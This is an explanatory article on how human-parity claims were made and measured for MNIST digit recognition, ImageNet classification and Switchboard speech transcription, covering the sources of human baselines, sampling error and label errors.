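# Human parity claims on MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard before 2018

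## What a human parity claim compares, and where MNIST's human error rate came from

Between 2012 and 2017, several research groups reported that machine-learning systems had matched, beaten or come very close to human performance on three long-used tests. In MNIST, a system has to name the handwritten digit in each of 10,000 small test images. In ImageNet, it has to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In Switchboard, it has to transcribe recorded telephone conversations between strangers.

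MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with reference answers on which researchers score and compare systems. The human baseline is the error rate of one or more people on the same test. A system has human parity when its error rate is equal to or lower than that baseline. A label error is a test item whose reference answer is wrong, so a person or system that gives the right answer is marked wrong. A benchmark is saturated when scores have reached the human baseline, or the limit set by label errors, so that it no longer separates good systems.

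A parity claim therefore compares two numbers, but the evidence for them is rarely equal. Papers usually describe the system and test behind the machine's score in full. The human figure may come from a single annotator, as ImageNet's 5.1% does, or have no traceable origin, like the 4% that speech researchers long quoted. Before deciding when a machine reached parity, a reader has to find out where the human figure came from, including who took the test and how, and then compare the two scores.

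### How far chance moves an error rate

A test set is a sample. Had its makers drawn different digits from the same writers, the same system would have made a few more errors or a few fewer. If the true error rate is p and the test has n independent items, the measured rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95% of results fall within two standard deviations of the true rate. For a system with 1% error on 10,000 images this comes to 0.1 percentage points, or 10 errors either way. To halve the spread, a test needs four times as many items.

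This was a practical worry for the people who made MNIST. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues (1995) recall that they had earlier used a test set of 2,007 postal digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Once their systems got down to about 3% error, or 60 digits, the statistical uncertainty made them uncomfortable and they wanted more digits. The formula gives a spread of nearly 8 errors on those 60.

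### Two collections of handwriting

MNIST's digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the late 1980s, the Census Bureau wanted machines that could read handwritten forms, and NIST gathered samples to test them on, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025). Most samples came from Census Bureau field staff across the country. NIST added samples from 500 high school students in Maryland as a harder test from a new population.

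NIST then held a competition in which entrants trained their systems on the census workers' digits and NIST scored them on the students'. Many entrants had seen error rates below 1% on census digits they had held back for checking, but did much worse on the students' digits. The AT&T group also objected to this setup because their methods matched a classifier's capacity (roughly, its number of free parameters) to the training data, which makes sense only if the training and test digits come from the same kind of source.

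So they remixed the two collections. They sorted the students' digits by writer, put the first 250 writers into a new training set and the other 250 into a new test set, and added census digits until each set held 60,000 digits. They also scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box. The result was "modified NIST", or MNIST.

The test set thus originally had 60,000 images, but the 1995 experiments used only the first 10,000, and those became the standard test. LeCun and colleagues give no reason. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, suggest that the full set may have been annoyingly slow to process on the computers of the time. Léon Bottou was also a co-author of the 1995 work. They also found that teenage students wrote the first 5,001 test images and only 48 census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are much cleaner and cause few errors, so an MNIST score depends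 mostly on how well a system reads the students' digits.

### From 840 errors to 23

The 1995 paper compared eleven classifiers. The simplest, a linear classifier, gives each pixel a weight for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the largest weighted sum. It got 8.4% of the test images wrong. LeNet 1, a small convolutional network, which detects the same local features at every position in the image, got 1.7% wrong. LeNet 5 was larger and also trained on artificially distorted copies of the digits, which lowered the error to 0.9%. The best result, 0.7%, came from boosted LeNet 4, a committee of three networks in which the later members trained on digits that were difficult for the earlier ones.

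Progress after that was slow. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, used the published errors of four leading systems to calculate that a majority vote among them would have had an error rate of 0.35%. Only eight images were misclassified by all four.

The MNIST result that prompted comparison with human performance came from a Swiss laboratory. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) made six extra versions of the data by normalizing the digits to different widths, trained five networks on each of the seven versions, and averaged the outputs of all 35. The single networks had error rates between 0.29% and 0.59%, while the committee of 35 had an error rate of 0.23%, or 23 errors.

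The strength of the group's claim varies within the 2012 paper. The abstract begins by saying that traditional methods cannot match human performance on handwritten digits and that the new architectures can. A few lines later it calls the MNIST result "near-human", and the conclusion describes "human-competitive" results, a phrase the group used again in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013). "Near-human" is the accurate description, because the 0.23% error rate is above the 0.2% that the 2012 paper gives for people. In 2013 another group used DropConnect, a technique that switches off random connections during training, to reach 0.21%, still slightly above the human rate. The record Wagstaff cites, from 2021, is 99.87% accuracy, or 13 errors.

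### The source of the 0.2%

Cireşan and colleagues cite the 1995 AT&T paper for the human error rate. In its discussion, LeCun and colleagues say their best networks' scores can be compared to "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%". The paper describes no experiment behind this estimate, and does not report whether people read any digits to produce it, who they were, or how many digits they read.

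Keysers took the same figure from a different paper from the same laboratory, *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), by Simard, Le Cun and Denker. He called the 0.2% an estimate and noted that nobody had determined it for the whole test set. The 1992 paper predates MNIST. Its chart of results on the NIST digits has a bar marked "Human", but the text does not explain where that bar's value came from.

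These papers describe no experiment that measured the most quoted human error rate in digit recognition, 0.2%. The figure could still be right, because researchers who had spent years looking at digits may have had a good sense of their own error rate, and 0.2% is believable for the clean half of the test set.

MNIST's human error rate is harder to believe for the half of the test set written by students. A figure published in 1994 puts the human error rate on the students' digits at 1.5%. If that rate carried over to the 5,001 student images in the MNIST test, people would make about 75 errors on those alone. Boosted LeNet 4, which made about 70 errors on the whole test, would then have reached human parity in 1995. This calculation is rough because the 1.5% does not refer to exactly these images, but it shows how much a parity claim on MNIST depends on a human error rate that nobody documented.

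### Postal digits, where people did take the test

The AT&T group did measure people on the older set of 2,007 postal digits, usually called the USPS test set after the US Postal Service. Simard and colleagues report that two members of their group labelled all of it by hand, with an error rate of 2.5%. The two people's answers also differed from each other on 2.5% of the digits. Each person missed about 50 digits, so they would have disagreed on about 100 if their mistakes had been entirely separate. They disagreed on only about 50, so they must have given the same "wrong" answer on up to 25, as one would expect if some images were misleading or some labels false.

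The full account of this measurement seems to be lost. In *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007), Chaaban and Scheessele trace a 2.5% figure, very likely from the same experiment, to a 1991 internal AT&T report by Bromley and Säckinger. They wrote to both authors, but neither could produce a copy.

A second measurement dates from 2002, when Dong, Xiong and Suen gave four people the test digits on printed sheets, about 120 to a page, and found an error rate of 1.51%. Chaaban and Scheessele objected that a reader stuck on one digit could compare it with others on the same page. They also objected that the readers wrote their answers by hand, so someone had to read that handwriting to type the answers into a spreadsheet.

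Their own experiment removed both problems. Four undergraduates saw the 2,007 digits on a screen, one at a time and in random order, and answered with the mouse over three sessions of about an hour. Three made 47 errors each and the fourth made 65, an average error rate of 2.57%. Leaving out four digits with evidently wrong labels lowered the average to 2.37%. This is the best documented human error rate for digits, though four students at one university are a small sample.

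People who took a test got between 1.5% and 2.5% of postal digits wrong, roughly ten times the MNIST estimate. The images probably account for a good part of the difference. A program had cut the postal digits out of whole ZIP codes, and LeCun and colleagues explain that it sometimes left in stray ink or cut off an essential stroke, so a 7 might lose its top bar and look like a mislabelled 1. These "butchered" characters made up about 2% of the test set, or some 40 digits. If the students had missed all of them, their other errors would come to about 0.4%, not far from the MNIST figure. That is the most that bad cutting could explain, since the students presumably guessed some of these digits right. Chaaban and Scheessele do not report which digits the students missed.

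Simard and colleagues proposed a method that compares two images after allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness. It made 2.6% errors on the postal test, and 2.4% with a small adjustment. Their own colleagues' figure for humans was 2.5%, so the adjusted method reached human parity by the definition above, twenty years before the Swiss committee, though nobody seems to have celebrated it. Simard and colleagues did not claim parity and gave the human figure only to show how hard the test was. They were right to be cautious, because the margin is two digits and the sampling spread on this test is about seven.

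### Twenty errors against twenty-three

If the 0.2% human error rate is correct, a person would make about 20 errors on 10,000 images. The standard error is √(0.002 × 0.998/10,000), or about 0.045 percentage points, which is 4.5 errors. A person with a true error rate of 0.2% would therefore make between 11 and 29 errors on most test sets of this size. Cireşan's committee made 23 errors and DropConnect made 21, both within that range. Boosted LeNet 4, the best machine of 1995, made 70. By 2012, the gap between the best machine and the human rate was too small to detect with MNIST's test set.

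When both parties answer the same items, a finer comparison uses only the items that exactly one of them got wrong, as Yadav and Bottou explain. Suppose the first system misreads 40 digits that the second reads correctly, and the second misreads 10 that the first reads correctly. The difference of 30 is well above the threshold for 95% confidence, which is 1.7 times the square root of 50, or about 12. A difference of four can be enough if only one system made errors that the other didn't. But this method requires a list of the digits each party missed, and the 0.2% human error rate comes without one.

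### Wrong labels and worn test digits

With so few errors left, label quality starts to matter as much as how well the classifier reads the digits. Cireşan and colleagues say that many of the 23 digits their committee misread have broken or strange strokes or the wrong label. In 20 of those cases, the committee's second guess matched the official label. Keysers had already pointed out that nobody could tell some of the 3s from 5s, or 4s from 9s, by the image alone. He gives the example of a digit labelled 9, although one might prefer a classifier that called it a 4.

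*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. MNIST's rate must be far lower. At 3.3%, 330 of its test images would be mislabeled, and a committee that disagrees with only 23 labels would have had to repeat nearly all of those mistakes. MNIST as a whole has at least four confirmed errors. Four wrong labels in the test set would amount to 0.04 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the committee's error rate and the human estimate.

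Published error rates on MNIST may also be too low because researchers have reused the same test images. MNIST has no separate validation set for choosing settings, and Keysers warned that researchers would be tempted to try many variants on the test images and report the best. To check for this effect, Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that AT&T had never released and ran a range of systems on them. A version of LeNet 5 went from 0.82% error on the official test to 1.08% on the recovered digits. The best system they tried, a committee of three networks, went from 0.24% to 0.32%. Error rose for every system, though for some single systems the rise was within the margin of error. The ranking of the systems hardly changed.

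Yadav and Bottou take this as good news, and it is for choosing between two networks. *Pervasive Label Errors* similarly reports that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked. Both findings are less reassuring for a parity claim, which compares a machine's absolute error rate with a human figure from outside the ranking. A shift of 0.08 points is more than twice the gap between the machine's 0.23% and the human 0.2%.

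### Whole numbers

All these figures are for single digits, but people rarely need to read just one digit. Yadav and Bottou had traced each image to its writer, and Wagstaff used their data to assemble 10,000 five-digit ZIP codes, each in one person's handwriting. The best network in her comparison misread 0.83% of the single MNIST digits and 2.99% of the ZIP codes. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misread 2.07% of the digits and 7.00% of the ZIP codes. If errors were independent, a single-digit error rate of e would give a five-digit error rate of 1 − (1 − e)^5, or about 4.1% for the network. The measured rate was somewhat lower, probably because ZIP codes contain a different mix of digits and some digits are easier to read than others. About half of the network's wrong answers were other valid ZIP codes, so a sorting machine would have sent those letters to the wrong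 town without flagging an error.

The old human estimate of 0.2% per digit becomes 1% for a ZIP code by the same formula. People would likely do better than that, because they don't read the digits one by one. In one of Wagstaff's examples, the last digit could be a 5 or a 9, and a clear 9 by the same writer two places earlier makes the 5 more likely. The classifiers she tested looked at each digit separately, so they could not use this clue. She did not test any people, so the ZIP codes have no human baseline.

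## Measuring a person on ImageNet: one annotator, 1,500 images and a 5.1% error rate

The researchers who measured ImageNet's human error rate documented the test images, the interface and the annotator's training, and counted the images that the annotator and the best system of 2014 each got wrong. But the figure is based on the answers of one man, who worked in the laboratory that organized the contest.

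### The task and its labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest behind the benchmark. Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation, each with one official label, and 100,000 test photographs without labels. The 1,000 classes include about 120 breeds of dog. A system names five classes for each test image, and the organizers' server compares them with the hidden labels. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses is the official label. Systems get five guesses because a photograph may show a desk, a laptop and a mouse while its label names only one of them.

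A person can make errors on ImageNet even though people supplied its labels, because the labelers had an easier task than the annotator being tested. The organizers typed the name of a class, such as "whippet", into image search engines. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, whether each resulting picture contained a whippet. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organizers kept it if a convincing majority said yes.

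No worker had to choose among the 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the workers did not even know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. A worker who saw a Norwich terrier under the heading "Norfolk terrier" could easily say yes, and the search engine's mistake would become the official label.

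### Finding someone who could do it

GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in 2014, had a top-5 error of 6.7%. Andrej Karpathy, who shared an office with the organizers at Stanford, wanted to know how a person would compare. He built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with similar classes placed together and 13 training photographs for each class. The annotator scrolled through the list or searched it, then clicked on five classes.

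Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, recalls that he first thought of hiring Mechanical Turk workers, then undergraduates, and then held a labelling party for members of his laboratory. He also tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list of classes to about 100. People still overlooked classes, and their error rates reached 13 to 15%. In the end he decided to label the images himself.

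He is annotator A1 in the published results. He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which took some 25 hours. He got 76 wrong, an error rate of 5.1%. A second annotator, A2, practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of A2's errors came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

### Karpathy against GoogLeNet, image by image

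Because both Karpathy and GoogLeNet answered the same 1,500 images, Russakovsky and colleagues could count where they differed:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Karpathy wrong | 46 | 30 |

GoogLeNet made 102 errors on these images, or 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues compare the two error rates as if they came from separate samples, and find a 2.2% probability of a human lead this large if the two were equally good. The paired comparison that Yadav and Bottou recommend for MNIST gives a stronger result. GoogLeNet alone was wrong on 72 images and Karpathy alone on 46, for a total of 118. The difference is 26, which exceeds the 95% confidence threshold of 1.7 × √118, or about 18. So Karpathy was very probably better at this task than the best machine in 2014.

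Of the annotator's 76 errors, 50 reflect gaps in his knowledge of the classes more than a failure to see what was in the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 28 (37%) to fine-grained classes, such as breeds of dog or species of monkey, 18 (24%) to not knowing that the right class existed, and four to having too few examples. An annotator might reject "kelpie" for a brown dog, for instance, because all 13 sample kelpies were black. Without these 50 errors, he would have missed 26 of the 1,500 images, or 1.7%.

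GoogLeNet made only seven fine-grained errors. It missed 22 images because the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a stem, while Karpathy missed none for that reason. It also had trouble with colour filters, sketches and plush toys.

The two annotators' errors overlapped little. Of the 204 images that both labelled, both got only five wrong, an error rate of 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got ten wrong, or 4.9%. The comparison favours people because an image counts as correct if either annotator got it right, which allows them up to ten guesses between them. Russakovsky and colleagues call this combined annotator "optimistic".

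### The claims of February 2015

Five months after Karpathy's post, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft Research reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They had changed the rectifier, a standard component of neural networks that passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero. Their version multiplies negative inputs by a factor that the network learns. They also found a better way to set a deep network's starting weights, and combined six networks for the final result. They wrote that, to their knowledge, this result was the first to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet.

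Within days, Ioffe and Szegedy reported an error rate of 4.82%, also with six networks, in *Batch Normalization* (2015). Their method standardizes the inputs to a network's layers during training, which lets the network learn in far fewer steps. They wrote that their result exceeded the estimated accuracy of "human raters", although the 5.1% human error rate came from a single rater.

Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful, explaining that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator and a random subset of 1,500 images. They also said that their result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. Their system made no errors in 113 of the classes but missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

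Both systems meet the definition of human parity, since their error rates are below 5.1%, but Karpathy's sample is too small to show that either was better than he was. By the sampling formula, his 76 errors in 1,500 images give a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. The 95% interval for his true error rate therefore runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and both machine scores are well inside it. An error rate of 4.94% on 1,500 images comes to 74 errors, two fewer than Karpathy made.

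Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the human score, because the machine's score is based on 100,000 images and has a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. For a gap of 0.16 points to amount to two standard deviations, Karpathy would have had to label about 75,000 images, which would take 1,250 hours at one image a minute. A paired comparison might have needed fewer images, but He and colleagues compare only the overall rates.

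### Effort against error

On 14 February 2015, Karpathy added a reply to his post. He was astonished by the speed of progress but objected to treating his score as the human level. He wrote that human accuracy "is not a point" but lies on a curve, with error falling as effort rises. His own error rate was 5.1%, while colleagues with almost no training and less patience had rates of up to 15%. From the types of errors he had made, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic lower bound.

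GoogLeNet had beaten most of Karpathy's laboratory in 2014, and the Microsoft system was about level with Karpathy. Neither was close to the group of experts he imagined, but the 3% and 2% are extrapolations, and nobody had assembled such a group. Karpathy was right that one number cannot represent all people, but parity is impossible to test if the baseline moves to a more dedicated expert whenever a machine catches up. Researchers have to fix the amount of training and the number of annotators before the comparison.

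The best single network that He and colleagues trained had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images, and they got below 5.1% only by combining six networks. Karpathy's error rate was slightly lower than the single network's, again by less than the sampling error.

### Five trained people and more than one right answer

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues published the most thorough human measurement five years later, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They objected to the earlier measurement's scoring and the size of its human sample. Allowing five guesses can make a hard distinction trivial, since ImageNet has five classes of turtle and a system that recognizes a turtle can name them all. Allowing only one guess is too strict, because the official label may refer to a picket fence behind a wedding party.

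The researchers therefore allowed one guess per image but accepted any label that was valid for it. Three of them spent three months reviewing 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images, marking each as correct or incorrect. For the dogs that were hardest to identify, they consulted a judge with 20 years' experience of dog competitions. About 18% of the ImageNet validation images had more than one correct label.

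Five of the authors then took the test themselves. They trained on separate images, with extra practice on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. Over 28 days, each labelled 1,000 ImageNet validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. Three of the five had seen the test images while reviewing predictions, so they avoided the data for six months before the test. The highest scorer was one of the two who had not seen the images before.

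On the ImageNet images, the five people were right 91.9% to 97.3% of the time. The best model, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that only the latest models, from 2020, were on a par with their best labeller. Even that may slightly overstate how well the models did. The best labeller made about 27 errors and the best model about 45, a difference of 18. If they had no errors in common, a difference of about 14 (1.7 × √72) would be enough for 95% confidence that the labeller was better, and any shared errors would lower that threshold.

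All five people also scored 3 to 9 points above the level models had reached in early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. This is the best evidence that those claims were premature for trained people. It does not show that Karpathy's score was wrong, because the 2020 labellers had more training and a different scoring rule.

Shankar and colleagues found that people's lead over the best model was largest on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, at 4 points on ImageNet and 10 points on ImageNetV2. Every model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, typically by 5 to 8 points, while each person's two scores were within a point of each other. Some of the models' accuracy evidently depended on details of the original dataset that made no difference to people.

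### The mistakes that remained in 2022

By 2022 models had overtaken people under this stricter scoring too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a three-billion-parameter model made on the 20,000 validation images Shankar and colleagues had reviewed. A panel of five reviewers judged that 298 of them, or 44%, were correct or unclear answers, or had a faulty official label. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car that nothing else marked as a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

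That left 378 real mistakes. The panel rated about 40% of these (about 23% of the original 676) as "major", meaning that they would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes. One example was calling dough a jigsaw puzzle.

The reviewers also rescored the best labeller from 2020 with the updated labels. On the same 1,000 images, this person was right 97.4% of the time and a second model, Greedy Soups, 98.6%, or 26 errors against 14. The difference of 12 is just above the threshold of 11 that would apply if they had no errors in common, so the model was probably better overall. The person still led on object classes, with 99.0% against 98.8%, but with one image per class, that lead amounts to a single image.

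### How many labels are wrong

Label errors matter for all of these comparisons, and estimates of their number have grown. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. Northcutt and colleagues, who surveyed ten datasets including MNIST, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images contained objects from several classes, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

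Much of this growth probably comes from stricter checking. One corrected image shows a sidewinder that had been labeled a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes look almost the same to a non-expert, so a quick look at 1,500 images would not catch an error like this. The annotators settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

The organizers divided one pool of images at random into validation and test sets, so the test labels should be about as bad as the validation labels. If 12% are wrong, about 180 of Karpathy's 1,500 images were mislabeled, yet he missed only 76. He must then have included the wrong official label among his five guesses more than 100 times. An annotator who could not tell two snakes apart, for example, could list both. Top-5 scoring therefore hides a good deal of label error for both people and machines.

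Models can also learn how ImageNet's labels tend to be assigned from over a million examples, whereas Karpathy had 13 pictures per class. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 images with several objects in a sample of 10,000. In 650 of them, most people chose a different main object from the one the official label named. Pictures of soldiers in spiked helmets, for example, tend to be labelled "pickelhaube", but people tend to choose "military uniform". Where most people disagreed with the official label, models still predicted it far more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?*, an earlier paper that relabelled the validation set, similarly found that recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones.

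The newest labels show the same pattern. Volkov and colleagues report that EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, gets 91.3% of images right on its first guess under the old labels and 91.4% under the new ones. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. Some rise is expected because the new scoring accepts any valid label. EVA-02 probably gains so little because it had learned to reproduce many of the old labels' mistakes.

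Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) ran 66 models trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 validation images that all of them got wrong on the first guess. By the new labels, 61% of those Guo could classify had a wrong official label, and another 26% showed several labelled objects. Only 204 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. By this measure ImageNet is close to saturated, but the exact limit depends on whose corrections one accepts. For 14% of the images, the new labels and the earlier relabelling disagree about whether the official label is right.

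## Measuring transcribers on Switchboard: Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%

For almost twenty years, speech researchers quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. The figure comes from a 1997 article by R. P. Lippmann, and *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still used it as the human baseline. A group at Microsoft checked the source and found that Lippmann credited the number to a "personal communication" and gave no data.

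Microsoft's Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the human error rate themselves. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, published in October 2016, they reported 5.9% for professional transcribers and a very slightly lower rate for their own system. They wrote that nobody had reported human parity for conversational speech before. Five months later, IBM's Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported a rate of 5.1% for their best transcriber on the same recordings, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Neither company's system had reached parity by that baseline.

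### Word error rate

A transcriber can substitute a wrong word, delete a word that the speaker said, or insert one that the speaker didn't say. A scoring program lines up the transcript with a reference transcript, counts these errors and divides by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "and I think it was fine" and the transcript reads "I think it is really fine". The transcript lacks "and", has "is" instead of "was", and adds "really". That makes three errors against the reference's six words, an error rate of 50%.

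Microsoft's transcribers made 2.6 substitutions, 2.7 deletions and 0.7 insertions per 100 words of Switchboard. These rates add up to 6.0, but the published total is 5.9% because Microsoft rounded each figure separately. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so 5.9% is roughly 1,260 errors, and a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 words.

### Two ways to measure a professional

Both companies used the NIST 2000 test set, which has two parts. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and family talk about whatever they like. Each part has 40 conversation sides. A side is everything recorded at one end of the line.

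Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech to a large transcription vendor every week. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the text. One week the researchers included the NIST recordings without identifying them, to measure the error rate of professionals doing their normal work. The transcribers got the same short segments as the speech recognizer, usually a sentence or less from one speaker, without the other side of the conversation.

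IBM hired Appen, its usual transcription supplier, which knew about the experiment. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth, more senior one checked their transcripts. Appen chose all four for the quality of their past work and briefed them on the conventions used in the reference transcripts, such as how to write contractions and partial words. Each of the three listened to the audio three or four times, and the checker listened once or twice more. The transcribers could also hear a speaker's whole side of the conversation, which Microsoft's transcribers could not.

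The table gives word error rates in percent, with the two companies' machines for comparison:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Appen transcriber 1, before checking | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Appen transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Appen transcriber 2, before checking | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Appen transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Appen transcriber 3, before checking | 5.7 | 8.0 |
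| Appen transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft's vendor, after checking | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's machine | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's machine, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

An early version of the Microsoft report gave both the machine and the human transcribers an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, and noted that before rounding, the machine had made about a dozen fewer errors. The machine's later lead of 0.1 percentage points amounts to only about 21 words. Microsoft applied three standard significance tests and found no reliable difference between the machine and the transcribers. That is enough for parity, which requires only a tie, but it doesn't show that the machine was better.

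### A small gap on Switchboard and a large one on CallHome

The two measurements of human error on Switchboard are fairly close. Microsoft's 5.9% falls within the range for Appen's three transcribers before checking, 5.3% to 6.1%. The range after checking is the fairer comparison, because a second person had also corrected the Microsoft transcripts. Microsoft's figure is 0.3 points, or about 64 words, above the worst of the three checked results, 5.6%.

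IBM used the best of its three transcribers as the human level. That person's error rate was 0.8 points lower than that of Microsoft's vendor, a gap of about 170 words. If the two transcripts shared no errors, they would contain about 2,350 in total, and the paired rule used above for MNIST and ImageNet would put the 95% threshold at 1.7 × √2,350, or about 82 words. Errors tend to cluster in mumbled or noisy passages, so the true threshold is probably higher, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

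IBM's choice of the best transcriber as the human benchmark also determined its verdict on its own machine. The machine's 5.5% error rate was slightly lower than transcriber 1's after checking, so IBM could have claimed parity with one of its three professionals. Saon and colleagues instead wrote that parity on Switchboard was attainable but not yet achieved.

On CallHome, however, Microsoft's 11.3% is well above Appen's range, which was 6.9% to 8.7% even before checking. It is 4.5 points higher than the best checked transcript, a difference of about 970 of 21,600 words. IBM attributes this gap to dropped words. Microsoft's transcribers left out 6.5 words in every 100, about 1,400 in all. The ten items they dropped most often, mainly short words such as "I", "and" and "it", account for 444 of these, compared with 135 for the ten that IBM's best transcriber dropped most often.

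One possible reason, Xiong and colleagues suggest, is that professionals may leave out words they are unsure of or have to work too fast to catch everything. Another is that the transcribers lacked context. Stolcke and Droppo's *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) points out that Appen's transcribers could get used to a speaker's voice and vocabulary, which should help most when relatives talk about people and events that an outsider doesn't know. Even so, IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times where the reference had "Bentsy", and Microsoft's wrote "Bensi" seven times.

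The context explanation fits the numbers, since the same difference in method raised the error rate much less on Switchboard, where strangers have to explain themselves to each other. But the two experiments also differed in effort, selection and briefing, and neither company tested these factors separately. Whatever the cause, Microsoft's claim of parity on CallHome depends on a human baseline that three other professionals beat easily. IBM called parity on that part of the test "a distant dream".

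### Speakers the machines had heard before

IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations. This objection applied to IBM's own system as well. Saon and colleagues wrote that their models were very good at memorizing speech patterns from training. If so, a good score on Switchboard partly reflects familiarity with those speakers.

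The training data also resembled the Switchboard part of the test far more than the CallHome part. IBM trained on 262 hours of Switchboard, 1,698 hours of Fisher (a later collection of similar calls) and only 15 hours of CallHome. IBM thought this shortage of family conversation explained why accuracy dropped more from Switchboard to CallHome for its system than for its human transcribers.

Stolcke and Droppo, both members of the Microsoft team, tested whether their machine benefited from having test speakers in its training data, the advantage IBM had in mind. They concluded that the four speakers who were not in the training data were harder to understand. The machine's average error rate was 7.5% for those four and 5.9% for the other 36, but the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed nearly the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%.

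The comparison with people is a good control that makes a large effect of memorization unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Error rates for individual speakers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the machine. An average over four speakers is therefore very uncertain, while the dispute over parity on Switchboard is about differences of less than one point.

### Microsoft's replies

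Microsoft answered IBM in the journal version of its report. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017) changed the title from "Achieving" to *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and their abstract described the human baseline as the error rate for "commercial bulk transcription". They stressed that this baseline reflected one of many possible levels of effort, chosen to represent existing industry practice. More transcribers, more training or a procedure for settling disagreements would probably lower the human error rate. Karpathy had made the same argument about his ImageNet score.

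In their conclusion, they also narrowed the claim to performance comparable to people's on conversations between strangers, given enough training data of the same kind. They conceded in a footnote that people could arguably do much better on CallHome with more effort and context, and added that a lack of matching training data had also limited the machine's performance there.

This is a reasonable defence of using the 5.9% to judge whether a company could replace its usual vendor with a machine. It supports the original title less well, because most readers would take "human parity" to mean more than parity with one supplier's weekly output.

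A third measurement shows that disagreement between transcribers depends on how carefully they work. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, compared different people's transcripts of the same speech at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings for research. According to Microsoft's summary, very careful transcripts differed from each other by 4.1% to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. These figures come from a 2003 test set with Switchboard and Fisher calls but no CallHome, so they can't show whether 5.1% or 5.9% is the better estimate, though they make the old 4% figure look plausible for very careful work.

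Xiong and colleagues point out that a human error rate on the Switchboard test measures how much two human transcripts disagree. NIST's transcript counts as the correct one because NIST made it first and took more care over it. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the differences between very careful transcripts were "judgment calls" over contractions, stumbles and rapid or unclear speech.

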